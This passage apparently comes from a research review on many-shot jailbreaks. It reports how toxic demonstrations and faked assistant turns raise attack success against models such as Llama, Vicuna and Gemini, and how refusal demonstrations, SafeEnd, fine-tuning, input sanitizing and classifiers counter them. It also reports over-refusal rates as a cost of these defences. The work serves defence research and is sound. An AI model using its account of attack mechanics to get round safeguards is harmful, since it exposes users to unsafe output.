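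These results fit the hypothesis but don't confirm it. Any model that follows instructions would probably give worse answers when told to follow bad examples, whether or not an inner conflict had caused its earlier mistakes. The hypothesis also doesn't explain why the same examples affect Gemini so much more than Qwen.

### Examples to continue and text to consult

"Following context" could mean following examples, documents or search results in a prompt. To test which of these matter, Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the same eight pieces of bad advice, either as an assistant's past answers or as extracts from documents, and then asked it 64 questions. They repeated this with ten separate sets of advice on each subject.

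When harmful financial advice was presented as past answers, 30.6% of the model's responses were misaligned, compared with 0.6% when it was presented as documents. With sports advice, the rates were 32.3% and 0.8%. Harmful text in the prompt was therefore not enough by itself to change the model's behaviour.

Further tests on the financial advice showed that the question-and-answer format was not enough to cause harmful output either, since the rate was zero when a label described the pairs as negative examples. An instruction to continue in the style of the text raised the rate for documents from 0% to 68.0%, but had no effect when the documents contained good advice. Harmful output therefore required both bad content and a cue to continue it.

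The source of the text affected one of the two models that Liu and colleagues compared. When instructed to continue the pattern, Gemini gave misaligned answers to about half of the questions, whether the financial advice came from the assistant's earlier turns or from a software tool. Grok 4.1 did so 35.2% of the time when the advice came from the assistant and 1.0% of the time when it came from a tool.

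Liu and colleagues also provide the best evidence that the effect spreads to unrelated subjects. They removed every question that involved money, physical risk, health, crime or a vulnerable person, which left 35 on subjects such as philosophy and creative writing. The rates for past answers barely changed, at 28.6% for finance and 31.4% for sports.

How close a question was to the subject of the examples mattered more when the model received a mixture of harmful and safe documents from a search. When the model was instructed to continue the documents' style, 18.8% of its answers to financial questions were unsafe, but only 4.5% of its answers to the full set of questions were misaligned. The 4.5% rate was not significantly different from the zero rate without the instruction.

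The effect depends on the model at least as much as on the subject. Liu and colleagues found clear effects in Gemini and Grok and a weaker one in Kimi K2.5, but none in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. Smaller open models from the Qwen and Mistral families showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples. Most of them refused or became incoherent, which would also keep their rate of misaligned answers low.

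## Refusal examples, training and filtering as countermeasures

Toxic examples in a prompt can weaken a model's refusals, and examples of refusals may strengthen them. Developers can add refusal examples to a prompt without changing the model. They can also train the model to resist toxic examples, or screen prompts before the model answers.

### Safe examples for models without safety training

*Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety* tested whether good examples in the prompt make a chatbot respond more safely to offensive remarks. The researchers worked mainly with OPT, a family of open models from Meta that have only been pretrained. Their examples came from ProsocialDialog, a collection of conversations in which one speaker says something unsafe and the other responds constructively, often by questioning or objecting to the remark. These responses resemble refusals but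 aren't always refusals.

A safety classifier rated 62.86% of OPT-6.7B's responses to ProsocialDialog conversations as safe when the prompt contained no examples. The share rose with more examples, for every model size and every method of choosing the examples.

They also tested the model on DiaSafety, a separate set of remarks that can provoke unsafe responses. The table compares examples with other methods.

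| Method | Safe responses |
|---|---|
| No examples | 57.79% |
| Instruction to be helpful and harmless | 62.14% |
| Safe examples chosen at random | 68.31% |
| Safe examples that share words with the remark | 71.16% |
| Safe examples with a similar meaning to the remark | 77.57% |
| Fine-tuning on safe responses | 74.23% |
| Director, which uses a safety classifier to guide word choice | 79.82% |

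Ten examples with a similar meaning came within about two percentage points of Director, a method that requires training. Random examples achieved about half the gain, so a developer doesn't need a close match for every remark. Even a pool of ten conversations made the responses much less toxic.

The model seems to have learned a fairly simple pattern. The benefit remained when the researchers shuffled the safe responses among the examples so that they no longer matched the remarks. The order of the examples also made little difference. This is consistent with the strong effect of order that Dai and Patel found, because here every example was safe, so the prompt always ended with a safe one.

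Human raters also compared responses from the larger OPT-30B with and without examples. On ProsocialDialog, they found the response with examples more prosocial in 71% of cases and less prosocial in 9%, but less engaging in 46% and more engaging in 35%. This contradicts the paper's claim that examples improved every quality. On DiaSafety, examples did make the responses more engaging. The raters often disagreed about engagingness, so the loss on ProsocialDialog is uncertain.

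These prompts contained no toxic demonstrations, and OPT had no safety training that such demonstrations could override. The results show that examples can make an unaligned model safer, but not that they can counteract toxic demonstrations.

### Refusals at the start of the prompt

Wei and colleagues tested refusal demonstrations against toxic ones by putting the developer's refusals at the start of the conversation, followed by the attacker's toxic demonstrations. The table shows attack success rates against Vicuna on AdvBench.

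| Refusal demonstrations | 1 toxic demonstration | 5 toxic demonstrations | 10 toxic demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 45% | 87% |
| 1 | 2% | 38% | 59% |
| 2 | 1% | 36% | 56% |

Two refusal examples prevented seven of every eight attacks that would otherwise have succeeded when the prompt contained one toxic demonstration. When it contained ten, they prevented only about a third, and more than half of the harmful requests still succeeded.

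With five toxic demonstrations, however, two refusals prevented only a fifth of the otherwise successful attacks, so the protection didn't decline steadily. Under the mixture theory, two refusals should divide the odds of a harmful response by the same factor however many toxic demonstrations follow, but the rates in the table imply factors of about 8.6, 1.5 and 5.3. Rounding affects the first factor, and the experiment covered only one model, so the irregular pattern may be partly due to chance.

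Refusal demonstrations also protected models against other jailbreaks. In one such attack, another language model repeatedly rewrites the request. Two refusal demonstrations lowered the attack's success rate from 20% to 2% on GPT-4, but only from 59% to 48% on Vicuna.

The refusal examples did little harm to ordinary use. With two of them in the prompt, Vicuna's average score on GLUE, a set of language tests, went from 70.3 to 69.8, while GPT-4's rose from 88.1 to 89.4. Response times increased by no more than 2%. But GLUE doesn't test whether the models began to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

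### One refusal after the request

Wei and colleagues suggested that refusals could also go after the existing conversation. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* tests a version of this idea called SafeEnd. The operator of the model adds one fixed refusal demonstration after the user's final request. If C is the earlier conversation, x the final request and S the refusal demonstration, the model receives

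C, x, S

and then generates its response. The operator uses the same demonstration for every user and every request.

The position of the refusal made a large difference. On HarmBench, toxic demonstrations had a 63.5% attack success rate against Llama-3.1-8B without a defence. The rate was 58.0% with the refusal at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it at the end. The refusal was the same in all three positions, so its wording can't explain the difference.

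The paper explains SafeEnd through the drift account, in which toxic demonstrations move the hidden state of the request away from refusal. It adds the shift caused by the refusal to the shift caused by the toxic demonstrations:

ΔZ(x) ≈ ΔZ_harm(x) + ΔZ_safe(x)

On this view, the refusal acts like a final training step in the opposite direction. The paper argues that one step is enough because safety training maps many harmful requests to a small region of refusals, so a single refusal pushes the model strongly toward that region.

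Like the other accounts that add up the demonstrations, this equation doesn't explain the effect of position. It also can't apply literally to a refusal placed after the request. Models such as Llama and Qwen process text from left to right, so the refusal can't change the request's hidden state. It can only change later states, including the one from which the model begins its response.

A simpler explanation is that models give more weight to the most recent examples. This would fit Dai and Patel's finding that toxic demonstrations had the most influence at the end of the prompt. SafeEnd ensures that the last example is a refusal.

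The table shows the attack success rates of toxic demonstrations against four models, with and without SafeEnd.

| Model | HarmBench, no defence | HarmBench, SafeEnd | AdvBench, no defence | AdvBench, SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 4.2% | 74.8% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 3.5% | 43.5% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% | 10.1% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% | 10.2% | 4.0% |

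The paper describes these as results for 32 demonstrations, but elsewhere it gives the same 63.5% for Llama with 64 demonstrations and the same 39.5% for Qwen with 256, so it is unclear how many demonstrations were used for the table. In a separate test, SafeEnd's protection didn't weaken as the number of toxic demonstrations rose from 32 to 256. The rate stayed at or below 4.2% for Llama and 3.5% for Qwen.

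SafeEnd also reduced the success rate of two multi-turn attacks, which lead a model towards harmful answers over a conversation, to 0.0% in all four models on both benchmarks. Without a defence, one of these attacks succeeded against GPT-4o every time on AdvBench. Such uniform results need independent replication before developers rely on them.

### What the protection costs

The same paper compared SafeEnd with other defences on Llama-3.1-8B. The success rates are for toxic demonstrations on HarmBench, and the added times are for a prompt with 64 demonstrations.

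| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63.5% | – |
| Perplexity filter | Checks how improbable the text of the prompt is | 56.5% | 0.9 s |
| In-context defence | Adds ten refusal demonstrations | 55.0% | 0.3 s |
| Goal prioritization | Generates and ranks five responses | 52.0% | 7.5 s |
| MTSA | Trains the model on multi-turn attacks | 28.0% | – |
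| MUSE | Trains the model with DPO on multi-turn conversations | 25.0% | – |
| SafeEnd | Adds one refusal after the request | 4.2% | 0.05 s |

A dash in the last column means the paper gives no added time. MTSA and MUSE took 5.5 and 4.2 hours to train.

SafeEnd only slightly increased refusals of harmless requests, which adding a refusal to every prompt can cause. On XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, Llama's rate of unnecessary refusals rose from 9.0% to 9.2% with SafeEnd and to 28.0% with MUSE. Qwen's rate on a second test, OKTest, doubled with SafeEnd, but only to 3.2%.

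Performance on ordinary tasks barely changed either. Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 78.1 to 77.8. The model still answered harmless questions that came before the refusal example, which shows that it didn't simply repeat the refusal it had just read.

### Refusal examples combined with safety instructions

Many developers put safety instructions in the system prompt. Wang and colleagues studied how demonstrations affect two such prompts. The role-oriented prompt described the model as a safe, helpful and harmless assistant, while the task-oriented prompt defined the model's task as giving helpful and safe responses. Both included an instruction to refuse harmful requests.

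The researchers added three benign or three refusal demonstrations to each prompt. They then tested AdvBench requests with six common jailbreaks, none of which used toxic demonstrations. The table shows the percentage of safe responses.

| Model | No prompt | Role | Role + benign | Role + refusals | Task | Task + benign | Task + refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 84.3 | 94.9 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 96.0 | 94.1 | 92.6 |
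| Qwen3-8B | 75.6 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 97.8 | 82.4 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 86.5 | 95.5 | 95.1 | 97.7 | 92.7 | 83.0 | 92.8 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 79.0 | 94.6 | 95.2 | 99.1 | 96.5 | 75.3 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3-8B with thinking | 52.0 | 90.8 | 85.8 | 77.6 | 77.4 | 72.5 | 61.5 |

Demonstrations weakened the task-oriented prompt in eight of ten comparisons. The largest drop was in Qwen-7B-Chat, where three benign demonstrations lowered the share of safe responses from 96.5% to 75.3%, below the 79.0% it achieved with no safety prompt. Refusal demonstrations also lowered the share, to 82.9%.

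Wang and colleagues conclude that demonstrations strengthen role-oriented prompts, but the evidence for this is weaker. They report average gains of about two percentage points, but these averages exclude the thinking version of Qwen3-8B, which their averages for the task-oriented prompt include. With all five models, the average change for the role-oriented prompt is +0.1 points with benign demonstrations and −0.9 with refusals. Across their four test sets, the average change was negative for both prompts and both kinds of demonstration, though it varied greatly.

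They suggest that demonstrations strengthen the role of a safe assistant but draw attention away from a task instruction. If the instruction contains L₀ tokens and the demonstrations L_F, they estimate that the attention on the instruction falls roughly in proportion to

L₀ / (L₀ + L_F)

If, for example, the instruction had 40 tokens and the demonstrations had 160, this ratio would be one fifth. But the same calculation applies to the similarly long role-oriented prompt, so dilution alone can't explain why the demonstrations affected the two prompts differently. The study also tested only one wording of each prompt, so the difference may come from the wording rather than from the distinction between roles and tasks.

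Developers need to test refusal demonstrations with the system prompt they will use, especially for reasoning models, because combining the two protections may not be safer than using one alone. The thinking version of Qwen3-8B became less safe with every combination in the table.

### Training and the power law

Anil and colleagues measured their power-law curve at several points during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both methods made harmful answers less probable at the start of the curve, which corresponds to a larger C, but neither reduced the exponent α.

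The difference matters because attackers can use more demonstrations when models accept longer prompts. If K, the curve's lower limit, is zero, the number of demonstrations needed to bring the negative log-likelihood down to a chosen value t is

n = (C / t)^(1/α)

The table uses invented values, with t = 3.

| C | α | Demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.5 | 16 |
| 24 | 0.5 | 64 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 256 |
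| 12 | 0 | No number is enough |

Doubling C makes the attack four times as long, while halving α makes it 16 times as long. If α is zero, extra demonstrations have no effect.

Anil and colleagues note that the longest context windows grew 2,500-fold during 2023, from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million. With α = 0.5, C would have to become 50 times as large to offset that growth. Training that changes only C therefore protects a model only up to some prompt length, which longer context windows can exceed. Reducing α close to zero would protect it at any length. Shortening the context window would also limit the number of demonstrations, but people need long windows for long documents.

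The researchers also trained models to respond safely to many-shot attacks. Even this did not prevent harmful responses in sufficiently long prompts.

### Fine-tuning combined with input sanitizing

Ackerman and Panickssery got a more encouraging result by combining training with input sanitizing. In input sanitizing, the company running the model removes any markers of user and assistant turns from a user's message, so the user's text can't pass for the model's own earlier answers.

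They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot prompts that ended with a refusal or, for insults, a polite answer. Half of these prompts used the standard markers and half used substitute labels, as they might after sanitizing. The other examples were ordinary conversations and number puzzles, included to preserve the model's normal abilities.

They then tested the model with the maximum number of demonstrations, which was 28 for the third set of harmful questions and 48 for the others. The table shows the share of appropriate responses, averaged over two judge models.

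| Test set | No defence | Sanitizing | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | 55% | 99% | 98% | 97.5% |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | 78.5% | 100% | 96% | 99.5% |
| Insults | 3.5% | 36.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Fine-tuning worked on all four sets, although the toxic demonstrations in training came only from the sources of the first set and the insults. The model had therefore learned something more general than how to handle those questions.

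Sanitizing alone was enough for the harmful questions but not for the insults. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that sanitizing worked so well partly because this small model had trouble understanding the substitute labels. They expect fine-tuning to have a clearer advantage in larger models.

The combined defence also changed the slope of the curve, which standard training had not done in the experiments by Anil and colleagues. On three of the four sets, adding demonstrations no longer made the harmful answer more probable. On the first set of harmful questions, the probability still rose, but slowly. From this slope, the researchers estimate that the protection would last until about 256 demonstrations, or four times the length of the context window they used.

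Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their better result to the substitute labels in the training data. Without these labels, they write, the fine-tuned model doesn't generalize beyond its training set. The two studies also used different models and ranges of demonstrations. Ackerman and Panickssery's experiment shows that training can flatten the curve up to 48 demonstrations, but whether it stays flat at several hundred is untested.

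### Effects of the training on other abilities

Ackerman and Panickssery also checked whether their defence damaged in-context learning, as Anil and colleagues had feared. The fine-tuned model did as well as the original on a task that required working out from examples how to label ones and zeros as odd or even. This suggests that resistance doesn't necessarily make a model worse at learning from examples, although the number puzzles in this model's training may have helped.

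The fine-tuned model also refused fewer harmless requests that sounded dangerous, while still refusing harmful ones. Training against attacks therefore doesn't have to make a model overcautious, even though unnecessary refusals rose sharply with MUSE. The difference probably depends on the mixture of training examples.

Fine-tuning made the model's responses somewhat worse in long, harmless conversations. In direct comparisons, two judge models both rated the original model's responses better more often than the fine-tuned model's. In conversations from Chatbot Arena, for example, one judge rated the original's response better in 53% of cases and the fine-tuned model's in 22%. Neither model gave an inappropriate response. The fine-tuned model used fewer explanations and lists, and the researchers think more varied training conversations would reduce the difference.

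They also tried activation steering, which either failed to weaken the attack or also disrupted ordinary use. Another version of the training also taught the model to predict the harmful answers inside the demonstrations, to help it better distinguish real assistant text from imitations. This flattened the curve very effectively, but the researchers rejected it because the model might also have learned the harmful behaviour.

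### Screening prompts and responses

A filter outside the model can block an unsafe prompt before it reaches the model, or check the model's response before the user sees it. A prompt classifier uses the whole prompt to estimate how likely it is to be an attack. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the operator can block the prompt, or add a warning or a refusal demonstration to it.

A prompt classifier can protect a model that has not been specially trained to resist toxic demonstrations, and the operator can update the classifier without changing the model. A response filter protects against harmful output whatever caused it. The two can work together, because a harmful answer may be easier to recognise than the prompt that led to it.

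In the SafeEnd comparison, a perplexity filter lowered the success rate of attacks on Llama in HarmBench only from 63.5% to 56.5%. Perplexity filters detect improbable text, so they are better suited to attacks that add strings of meaningless characters. Toxic demonstrations consist of ordinary sentences, so detecting them requires a classifier that evaluates their content.

A classifier also needs examples of what it should detect. *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety* points out that a classifier needs more labelled data and training to handle a new kind of unsafe input, whereas a developer can add a new safe demonstration immediately. Tests should include prompts as long as those the classifier will screen, because *LongGuard* found that detection becomes harder when a lot of harmless text surrounds an unsafe passage.

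Even a classifier with a low false-alarm rate can flag far more harmless prompts than attacks. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a classifier that detects 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts will flag about 105 harmless prompts for every attack it catches. Some of these could come from moderators or researchers who need help with a long collection of harmful conversations. An operator could refuse fewer harmless prompts by sending flagged prompts through a second check instead of refusing them all.

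### Protections already in use

Some protections come from product design. Anil and colleagues noted in 2024 that the ChatGPT and Claude.ai websites didn't let users insert invented earlier turns into a conversation. Developers who connect to a model directly usually control more of the conversation, so the model needs other protection there.

Some developers also use training as a countermeasure. Meta reported doing so for Llama 3.1, and Dai and Patel suspect the same of GPT-OSS-20B. Llama-3.1-8B was still vulnerable in several of the experiments described above, so a developer's report of such training isn't enough to judge how much protection it gives.

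The SafeEnd results suggest that some commercial models are also fairly well protected against toxic demonstrations. Even without an added defence, these attacks succeeded only about 10% of the time against GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though both models were much more vulnerable to multi-turn attacks. The tests can't show whether the resistance to toxic demonstrations comes from training, filters or both.
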